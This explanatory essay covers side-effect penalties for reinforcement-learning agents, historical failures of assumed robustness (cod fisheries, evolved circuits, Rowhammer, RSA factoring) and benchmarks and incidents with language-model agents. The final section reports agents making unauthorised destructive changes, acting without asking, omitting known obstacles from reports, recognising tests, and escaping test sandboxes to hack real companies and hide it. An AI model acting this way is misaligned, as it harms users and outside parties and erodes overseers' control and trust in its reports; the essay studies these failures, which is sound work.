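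These results come from 20 runs per setting in tiny grids, with an agent that knew exactly what doing nothing would lead to. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues also chose the β that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, whereas a designer without that measure would have to guess β.

### One meaningless goal in SafeLife

Computing whether every state can reach every other is impractical outside small grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a penalty that requires less computation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the green patterns already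 on the grid don't affect its reward.

Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent

r(s, a) − (λ/n)·Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, summed over n auxiliary goals.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, λ is 0.1, and the agent could earn 10 on that goal after doing nothing. An action that lowers this to 7 has a penalty of 0.3. So does an action that raises it to 13, because the penalty is the same for gains and losses of equal size.

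The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the auxiliary goal, so nobody chose the goal for its relevance. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue it, then trained on the real task with the penalty for another 3.9 million. The table compares this agent with an ordinary one that had no penalty.

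| Task | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent | Reward compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, with few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary auxiliary goal helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces what an agent could achieve on a wide range of goals, so the damage can be detected with almost any goal. They were also surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, and they don't fully know why. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above 0.5 it stopped moving.

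An agent trained with a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects on two of the tasks where nothing appeared at random. But it earned less reward, and usually none on the task where cells appeared at random. The main comparison tested agents on levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment on one task, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although the penalty still helped.

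The agent's reward doesn't divide the environment into fragile and robust parts, but the side-effect score used to test the agent does. It counts only changes to green patterns, because SafeLife's designers decided that those matter. Turner and colleagues even describe a harder task in which the agent has to move through either "fragile" green patterns or "robust" yellow ones. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can protect something nobody told the agent about, but not how the penalty affects components that the testers also overlooked.

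### Keeping future tasks possible

People often mind a side effect because it prevents something they might want later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

extra reward = β·D(s)·Σ F(i)·E[γ^Nᵢ(s)], summed over all future tasks i.

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps task i would take from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. If γ is 0.99 and putting flowers in a vase would take 5 steps, that task contributes 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, times its probability. If the vase is broken, the task contributes nothing.

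This version gives the agent a reason to snatch the sushi, because future tasks might involve sushi and the customer is about to eat it. To prevent that, the corrected reward replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s′ is the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have led to. By default the sushi gets eaten, so tasks that need it no longer count. The paper proves, only for environments without chance, that the corrected reward never encourages this kind of interference. In those environments, the reward also gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

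The tests used small grids, including puzzles in which the agent collects coins and has to get past boxes without trapping them. The numbers are averages per episode.

| Extra reward | Interferences with sushi | Vases broken | Boxes trapped, one-box test | Side effects, two boxes | Side effects, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
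| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with a default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three boxes and removed about two thirds of the side effects. Çağatan and Zhao later gave the one-box puzzle, which dates from 2017, to four language models without any such reward. The models' hidden scores were 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible ones, so the puzzle still exposes the problem.

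The 2020 paper also reverses the earlier advice about baselines. Suppose an agent has to open a door to go shopping, and a draught will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline skips only the agent's last action, the agent receives its penalty when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break anyway, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline assumes the agent never acted, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent closes the door.

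But a never-acted baseline also made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent restores what would have happened without it. People approve of this when it saves a vase but object when it destroys one. An undiscounted penalty avoids the conflict here, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty, but it also ignores every reversible harm, including someone being locked in a bathroom overnight.

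### What the designer still chooses

All three methods remove the labels on individual components. They leave the designer with other decisions.

| Method | What the penalty or reward protects | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Access to possible states | The state description, the baseline, any weights on states, and β |
| Attainable utility preservation | Ability to pursue auxiliary goals | What the agent observes, how it generates the goals, what counts as doing nothing, and λ |
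| Future tasks | Ability to complete later tasks | The likely tasks, the default policy, and β |

The state description matters most when an agent gains new actions. If the model used by the robot with the cutting tool includes a state in which the wall has a hole, and the robot can't fill the hole, cutting through makes every state with an intact wall unreachable. Relative reachability then penalises the cut as soon as the robot gets the tool, even if nobody has listed the wall as fragile, which is an advantage over a fixed split. But if the model has no such state, as in the original example, the penalty misses the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore class relative reachability as a method for side effects that the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues rely less on hand-picked variables because their network learns from views of the grid, though someone still decides what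 those views contain.

The protection can weaken as the agent becomes more skilled. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options. Suppose a robot learns to glue vases together so well that its model records them as whole. Breaking a vase is then reversible for the robot, so the undiscounted penalty disappears, even though the family may not consider a mended heirloom as good as the original.

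Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline either. In an example from the relative reachability paper, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance by comparing it with that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. A similar baseline would suit the car, as long as a competent driver is available.

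Later methods still require such a comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the baseline in which the agent skips one action, and averages the losses across several value functions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for how often an action causes harm compared with a reference action. For a patient with an early-stage disease, the harm of surgery might seem large compared with a less invasive treatment but small compared with no treatment. The designer either names the reference action or supplies a policy that chooses it.

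Designers must also judge which gains and losses count. With a never-acted baseline, versions of relative reachability that penalised only losses led an agent to disable its off switch, because staying on kept more states within reach. With versions that penalised gains too, the agent left the switch alone, but these versions can discourage improvements people want. The future-task paper's rule is to use the highest reward strength, β, that still lets the agent finish its task. This is more practical than the tuning in the earlier paper because it doesn't require a hidden safety score.

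In these methods, a few general choices, such as the baseline, therefore determine much of the split. Making them takes less work than labelling every object in a house, and the resulting penalty can respond to a new tool. But a mistake in one of them can affect more than mislabelling a single vase would, because a bad baseline can distort how the agent treats everything it touches. None of the three sets of experiments gave a trained agent a new tool partway through, so they don't show how well a penalty tuned for one set of actions works for a larger one.

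## Historical and engineering cases of robust things that became disturbable

Unlike the agents in the side-effect simulations, cod fishermen gained new tools over time. Coal and then diesel engines let their boats fish almost anywhere, and cod, which people had reasonably thought inexhaustible, nearly vanished from the waters off Newfoundland. Engineers have seen similar reversals in electronic circuits, computer memory and cryptography.

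### Huxley's split

In his *Inaugural Address* (1883) to the conferences at the Fisheries Exhibition in London, the biologist T. H. Huxley asked whether people could remove all the fish that naturally live in an area. He answered that a salmon river is exhaustible, because people can stretch nets across it and catch every fish that passes, and that oyster beds may be exhaustible too. But he thought the cod, herring and mackerel fisheries were inexhaustible "in relation to our present modes of fishing".

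Huxley reasoned that these fish were so numerous that the catch was insignificant, and that their natural enemies killed so many that fishermen couldn't noticeably raise the death rate. At Norway's Lofoten Islands, cod arrived in shoals up to 180 feet thick. He calculated that a square mile of such a shoal held at least 120 million fish, while all the Norwegian fisheries took at most 80 million cod. If each cod in that square mile ate one herring a day, they would eat 840 million herring in a week, more than twice the Norwegian herring catch. He concluded that people took less than 5% of the cod and herring, and that regulating these fisheries would be useless.

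This argument is better than its reputation suggests, because it rests on a physical criterion, the share of all fish deaths caused by humans, and limits its claim to the fishing methods of the time. But when Huxley restated the conclusion a few paragraphs later, he left out the phrase about present methods. In the same address he also regretted that fishing had been so slow to adopt steam and machinery, and welcomed efforts to speed this up. He was therefore encouraging the change that could make the unqualified conclusion wrong.

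### The collapse of Newfoundland cod

Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the cod catch off Newfoundland and Labrador back to 1508 in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*. The annual catch stayed between 100,000 and 200,000 tonnes until the 1950s. Then European factory trawlers arrived, which could freeze their catch on board and fish at distances and depths, and in seasons, that had been impossible before. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968.

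A simple population model shows why the earlier centuries gave so little warning. Leaving out random variation, the stock next year is

B + r·(1 − B/k)·B − C,

where B is this year's stock, C is the catch, k is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the rate of growth when fish are few. Schijns and colleagues estimate r at 0.25 a year and k at 6 million tonnes, with a plausible range for k of 4 to 8.9 million. The stock replaces the most fish when it is at half of k, and can then make good a catch of about 380,000 tonnes a year. With a steady catch of 150,000 tonnes, the model settles at about 5.3 million tonnes, close to the unfished level. With a catch of 810,000 tonnes it never settles. Even at its most productive size, the stock would shrink by more than 400,000 tonnes a year.

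Holm, Hayes and Nicholls (2022), in *Comment on "Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada"*, argue that early catches were higher than the original paper's reconstruction assumes. If so, the stock withstood even more fishing before the trawlers came, and its long record of resilience was even more misleading.

The table shows the estimated weight of mature cod. The figures up to 1995 are sums of the age-group estimates in *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025). The last figure comes from *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026).

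| Year | Mature cod, thousand tonnes | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,508 | Industrial trawling is expanding |
| 1977 | 219 | Canada excludes most foreign fleets |
| 1989 | 864 | A new Canadian trawler fleet has replaced them |
| 1992 | 352 | Canada closes the fishery |
| 1995 | 10 | The lowest estimate |
| 2026 | 542 | Two years after commercial fishing resumed |

The estimates of Regular and colleagues also show that Huxley's second reason was no longer true by 1968. Their death rates imply that fishing killed about 52% of the seven-year-old cod alive at the start of that year, while everything else killed about 7%.

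People learned how much fishing the northern cod stock could withstand by exceeding that limit. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy*, the July 1992 closure of the fishery put about 30,000 people out of work. The government expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted until 2024.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the final crash. In the model of Regular and colleagues, natural causes account for most of the deaths in the early 1990s, partly because capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Others blame fishing, including illegal fishing, and Regular and colleagues accept that unreported catches could explain some of the deaths. Schijns and colleagues add that similarly cold water between the 1850s and the 1930s had no visible effect on catches. The earlier decline is easier to interpret, and it is strong evidence that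 fishing had come to control a stock it once barely affected. Mature cod fell by about 85% between 1962 and 1977, when fishing was killing more adult cod than natural causes were. This refutes Huxley's general claim about cod, but not the arithmetic for Lofoten, which concerned a different stock.

The recovery shows that a stock's classification can change without any change in the fish. In 2021, officials put the stock at 52% of the limit below which they class it as critical. A revised method later put the 2021 stock at 116% of a new, lower limit, although both methods estimated about 400,000 tonnes of mature cod. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) makes the objection in its title. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now classes the stock as healthy, but warns that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve more than the growth in biomass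 justifies.

### Circuits that evolved on real chips

Trawlers let fishermen do things they couldn't do before. By contrast, in a 1996 experiment at the University of Sussex, Adrian Thompson gave a search procedure a fixed set of parts, and it found a way to use them that no circuit diagram showed.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The task was for a 10 × 10 block of cells to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone without a clock or any outside components. This was hard because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each onto the real chip, scored the output, and bred the next 50 from the better strings with small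 random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit worked perfectly.

Engineers who use such chips assume that cells affect one another only through the wires between them, and that each cell outputs either a 0 or a 1. They follow design rules that keep these assumptions close enough to true. Thompson dropped the rules so that the search could use any physical behavior of the silicon.

Thompson discovered the hidden influence only when analysing the finished circuit. Tracing every path to the output showed that only about half of the cells and wires were connected to it. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, keeping each change that did no harm. Some cells with no path to the output still made the circuit work worse when held constant. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A few cells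 had effects that were too small to measure individually but became obvious once the program held several of them constant.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe a similar experiment with a simple arrangement of transistors. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. The search found a circuit whose output was a regular wave, but it wasn't an oscillator. It was behaving more like a radio receiver, according to Latest Electronic Products' *Radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), although nobody had listed radio waves among its inputs.

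Neither search modeled physics or optimized anything beyond its score. Each tried many circuits on real hardware and kept what worked, which was enough to exploit an unlisted channel. The parts stayed the same throughout, so these channels had been there from the start. A simulator that contained only the listed wires would have ruled these solutions out, so a safety check in that simulator would have missed them.

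The experiments are weaker evidence about harm, because the extra influences helped the circuits do what the experimenters wanted and nothing broke. Both searches also had unusually free access to the hardware. Digital designers use the same kind of chip reliably because they avoid most of the connections that Thompson's search could make.

### Memory cells that stopped being independent

Unlike the cod fishery, computer memory became disturbable because the component changed, without any change needed in the agent. Programs have always been able to read the same address many times, and programmers assumed that doing so left the data at every other address alone. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that in most of the memory they tested, repeated reads of one address could change data at others.

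A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip restores it many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and to read a cell, the chip briefly raises the voltage on a wire that runs along its row. As manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them closer together, neighbouring rows began to interact electrically. Each time the chip raises and lowers the voltage on one row's wire, cells in the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If this happens often enough before the chip next restores a cell's charge, the cell loses so much that its bit changes.

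Suppose a full cell holds 100 units of charge, the chip reads anything below 50 as empty, and ordinary leakage drains 20 units between top-ups. If each opening of the next row drains 0.001 units more, the cell can tolerate 30,000 openings between top-ups. In a denser chip where each opening drains 0.01 units, it can tolerate only 3,000. If ordinary programs never open one row that often, everyday use would reveal no fault in either chip.

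Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and found these errors in 110 of them, or 85%. The share was between 83% and 88% for each of the three manufacturers. According to *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of the work, the earliest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was affected. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) again gave the overall share as more than 80%.

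A designer who tested a module from 2009 and labeled its rows independent would probably have been right about that module but wrong about its 2013 replacement. Upgrading the hardware can invalidate a label even when the program stays the same, just as upgrading the agent can.

The case also shows a weakness in labeling actions by their purpose, as Kovalenko and Redchych do with "read". In 110 of these modules, reading one row often enough altered the data in another.

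### Security against a stated attacker

Cryptographers avoid calling a system secure without saying against whom. One standard form of definition is that a scheme is *(t, ε)-secure* if

P(A breaks the scheme) ≤ ε, for every attacker A that uses at most t steps of computation.

A full definition also specifies what counts as a break and what the attacker may see, such as encrypted versions of messages the attacker chose. A computer that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would get through every 56-bit key in less than a tenth of a second, but it would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. The longer key is safe from this attacker if the attacker has no better method than trying keys.

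This definition covers every strategy within the budget, including ones nobody has thought of, so a designer doesn't have to list attacks or guess what the attacker wants. This kind of security is a stronger requirement than the stability Farquhar and colleagues assume.

In practice, nobody can prove that most schemes meet the definition. Cryptographers assume that some mathematical problem is hard and estimate t from the fastest known way to solve it. For RSA, a widely used system invented in 1977, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a published number N. The number of steps in the best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

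exp(1.92·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit number, and a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much as an 896-bit one. The formula is only a rough guide at any particular size, but it explains why a given key size stays safe for only a limited time. As computing gets cheaper, attackers can afford more of it, so a key of fixed size becomes easier to break every year.

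Researchers use public factoring records to set these dates. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) quotes Nadia Heninger, a member of the team behind the 829-bit record, as saying that regular records are necessary for updating key-size recommendations. The recommended minimum was then 2048 bits. The dates must also account for how long the data has to stay secret. Someone can copy an encrypted medical file today and keep it until they can decrypt it, so a file that must stay private for 30 years needs a key that will still resist attack in 30 years.

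### The events of 2026

The factoring record stood at 829 bits for more than six years and was then broken twice in one month. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes how Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People," Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026) mentions the 896-bit record, which Steve Weis of Anthropic set with the help of its AI model Claude.

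| Date | Size of number | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 795 bits | Computer clusters |
| Early 2020 | 829 bits | 2,700 years of processor-core time |
| September 2026 | 862 bits | About 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, worth about $414,000 |
| September 2026 | 896 bits | Up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips |

AI coding agents helped Lu adapt existing software to graphics chips and tune it, which cut the cost of the longest stage about tenfold without new mathematics. A robot can similarly become more capable by getting better at using the actions it already has.

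A designer extrapolating from the records in August 2026 would have seen no new record since 2020. That gap was partly because few people had the money and patience to try, so it was little evidence of what a determined group could have done. Neither record threatens 2048-bit keys, and 1024-bit keys were already obsolete by the field's standards.

Some of the year's advances did involve new methods. The technology site iXBT, in *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with university researchers, made the best known attack on certain 1024-bit digital signatures 1,600 times more efficient. Ordinary hardware progress would take many years to produce an improvement of that size.

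In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

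According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". The affected systems were just as breakable the year before, and only people's knowledge had changed. The definition covers every attacker with a given budget, but in practice, expiry dates are based on published attacks. Designers can plan for cheaper chips, but they can't predict when someone will find a shortcut.

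### Labels that name an agent and a date

A designer could write the labels in a split in the same form. Component X would be robust with respect to a set of actions A, a planning budget t, a tolerance ε and a date D if

P_π(harm to X before D) − P₀(harm to X before D) ≤ ε

for every policy π that uses only actions in A and that an agent with budget t could find. As before, P₀ is the probability if the agent does nothing. The designer still has to decide what counts as harm, so the value judgement stays where it was. But the label now shows what would make it wrong.

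| Component | Bare label | Label that names its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cod stock | Inexhaustible | Safe while fleets take less than 5% a year; survey the stock every year |
| Neighbouring rows of memory | Unaffected by reading | Unaffected by up to 3,000 openings between top-ups, in this model of chip |
| 2048-bit key | Secure | Expected to resist an attacker with t steps until a stated year; review after each record |
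| Vase on a high shelf | Robust | Safe from a robot without an arm that pushes with up to 20 newtons; retest after any upgrade |

The cod row shows how such a label might have helped. Reported landings in 1954 were about 316,000 tonnes, more than 5% of the central estimate of 6 million tonnes for the stock before any fishing. An official who treated Huxley's estimate as a limit would have had a reason to recheck the label 14 years before the peak catch and 38 years before the closure. But the condition would have helped only if someone had measured the stock, and Canada's main survey of these cod began only in 1983.

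Zhang and colleagues' method already treats unknown features as locked, so it could handle expired labels by returning features to the unknown class. If a free feature returned to that class on its expiry date, or whenever the agent gained a tool, forgetting to renew a permission would inconvenience the user but leave the feature protected. This works only for components in the agent's description. In the objective of Farquhar and colleagues, an expired component could move to the fragile side, but the designer would have to supply a baseline for it and check that it is stable.

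The comparison with cryptography has limits. Computing steps are a natural measure of an attacker's strength because factoring is a computation, but no single number measures a household robot's capability in the same way. A robot pushing with twenty newtons of force may not move the vase, but it might get the vase moved by asking a visiting child to fetch it. A cryptographic definition also covers only attacks through the channels it describes. A burglar who finds the key on a piece of paper can read the messages without breaking the scheme in the formal sense. A split could fail in a similar way through any of the three ways around a list.

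Cryptography also has a community that tries to break its systems and publishes the results. From 1991 onwards, the RSA Factoring Challenges published numbers of increasing size, and anyone could see which had been factored. Designers of robots and software agents could set up similar challenges, such as a prize for getting an armless robot to dislodge a dummy vase. They would have to renew the prize for each generation of planners, and an unclaimed prize could mean that nobody had tried very hard.

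### Assumptions that held

These four cases can show that assumptions of robustness sometimes fail and how they fail, but not how often, because writers retell such cases for their failures. If engineers rely on 1,000 assumptions of robustness and 10 turn out to be wrong, books on engineering will mostly describe the 10, and a reader might conclude that such assumptions usually fail.

The memory study is less open to this objection, because Kim and colleagues reported results for every module they tested, including the 19 without errors. The factoring challenge is an even better record of successes and failures, because its organisers published the numbers before anyone knew which would be factored. Almost 50 years after RSA was invented, nobody has publicly factored a 2048-bit RSA number, although the sizes that people can factor have kept rising.

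More recent work on the lattice problems behind two of the post-quantum standards has not led to a practical attack. In late 2026 Anthropic published four papers on these problems, with results that unreleased Claude models had helped to find. iXBT's *Anthropic действительно совершили прорыв в криптографии, но это не взлом RSA* (2026) explains that one paper gives a quantum algorithm that scales much better than earlier ones on some of the problems. The algorithm's advantage appears only at sizes far beyond those in use. An independent group of cryptographers judged that a practical attack would need computing resources on a galactic scale, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) also found no practical effect.

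That result weakened the usual remedy of making the key larger, which adds less security for the affected problems than cryptographers had thought. The group expects the algorithm to improve further. It advises organisations to use the highest security level their systems allow and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. The assumption has held so far because its designers left a very wide margin.

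Even the cod case partly supports Huxley. Huxley had asked whether people could remove every fish from an area, and off Newfoundland they didn't. The stock fell to about 10,000 tonnes of mature fish, then grew back to more than 500,000 tonnes over three decades. But the stronger claim, that nothing people did could seriously affect the number of fish, was wrong. Huxley was also right to class salmon as exhaustible, which someone who judged the whole split by cod, its most famous entry, would miss.

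Thompson's experiment gives the clearest contrast between an assumption that failed and one that held. The assumption that cells interact only through their wires failed because it was a convention, true only when designers followed certain rules. Thompson also assumed that no configuration could damage the chip, which was true by construction, since every internal connection runs one way and no string of bits can join two outputs. The search could therefore try about 250,000 configurations, over 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, without checking whether they were safe. A better search would have been no more dangerous, because there was no damaging configuration to find. But the protection covers only configurations, so an agent that could also raise the chip's supply voltage could still burn it out.

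## Tests and incidents with language-model agents

A coding agent with access to a computer can do damage in far more ways than Thompson's search could. It uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and the access it needs for its work also lets it change things nobody asked it to touch. Researchers have measured how often agents do this in controlled tests. In 2026, agents from several companies also got into real organisations' systems during tests.

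### Completed tasks with unwanted changes

Suppose a user asks an agent for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. The user wants to run the script repeatedly without adding the same lines twice, so the agent writes it to empty the first file after copying it. The merged file is correct, but the user has lost the original contents of the first file.

This example comes from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of 150 tasks for coding agents. Each task has two hidden checks, one for whether the agent did the job and one for a particular kind of harm.

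| Model | Finished the task | Finished and did the harm | Finished without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These rates don't apply to everyday work, because Chen and colleagues searched for tasks that go wrong. A language model altered ordinary tasks slightly, by leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion. It tried up to five versions of each task, stopping when a weaker agent both finished the task and did damage. Human reviewers judged 4 of 25 sampled tasks to be invalid. The results are better evidence that tasks on which weaker models do damage often lead stronger models to do damage too. The harm check examines only the final state, so it would miss a file permission that an agent loosened and later restored.

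*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of changes the user has authorised, and almost any other change counts as a violation. For example, an agent that should only reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the company's internal ticket. Agents committed violations in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

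Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. The models had instructions to ask for clarification in such cases, for example if a user wants Alice's email about a plan forwarded and Alice has sent two with the same subject. They made changes without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, compared with a violation rate of 8.4% on the other tasks.

The violation rate also depended on connections between components. It was about 22% when the target belonged to something like a recurring series of meetings, and 9.4% when it stood alone. The risk to a ticket therefore depends partly on what links to it, and a label on the ticket alone doesn't capture this.

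People can disagree about what belongs on the authorised list. Three reviewers judged a sample of changes without knowing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them. If only changes visible outside the workplace counted, the overall violation rate would fall by half, to 7.6%. Requiring agents to confirm their actions first reduced violations by 52% to 71% in three models but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

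### Whether more capable models do less damage

Larger networks in simulations sometimes did more harm and sometimes didn't, and results for language-model agents are also mixed. On the office tasks, GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and its smaller version in 17.4%. The rate was 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.4% for the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. But Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Skill at finishing tasks was a poor guide to safety. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but DeepSeek's violation rate was three times as high.

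Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They score safety separately, as

1 − P(violation)·E[severity if there is a violation].

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. One of their examples is Replit's assistant, which deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, with the maximum severity of 1 each time, gets the same safety score of 0.99 as an agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with a severity of 0.25, although the first might be deleting databases while the second makes minor mistakes.

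Training against a known problem can help. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained the next model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. According to a copy of the results on the site OwnYourAI, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 to 0.88, a bigger gain than the previous three releases combined.

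GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, OpenAI found before releasing it in July 2026. Users soon reported similar behaviour. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one user who lost nearly every file on a computer during a cleanup and another who lost a production database when the model ran destructive tests on its own initiative.

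The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in OpenAI's tests of realistic browsing and professional work. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Mint also reports that OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes continued with projects without asking permission.

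In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. Its safety results did not show a similar gain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agentic work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. Mowshowitz interprets similar scores as a decline because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

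### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). OpenAI later said that it paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its security.

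Anthropic then searched its own test records and eventually found four incidents. In each, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The table is based on *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September.

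| Model | What it did outside the test | How its written reasoning treated the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other parties' systems after trying to abandon the task | Almost always as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company with the same name as the fictional one | As real, but as a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | As part of a simulation |
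| Internal research model | Broke into one company's system | As a copy of the internet, until it concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Meta and Google confirmed comparable cases. CNN reported the Meta case in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (September 2026).

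### Misconfiguration, capability and discounted evidence

Anthropic had assumed that its models could not reach the outside companies' systems, and on that assumption nobody needed to tell the models to leave them alone. The open connection made the assumption false before the exercises began. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. The earliest incident dates from January, and the mistake went unnoticed for months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected the activity themselves.

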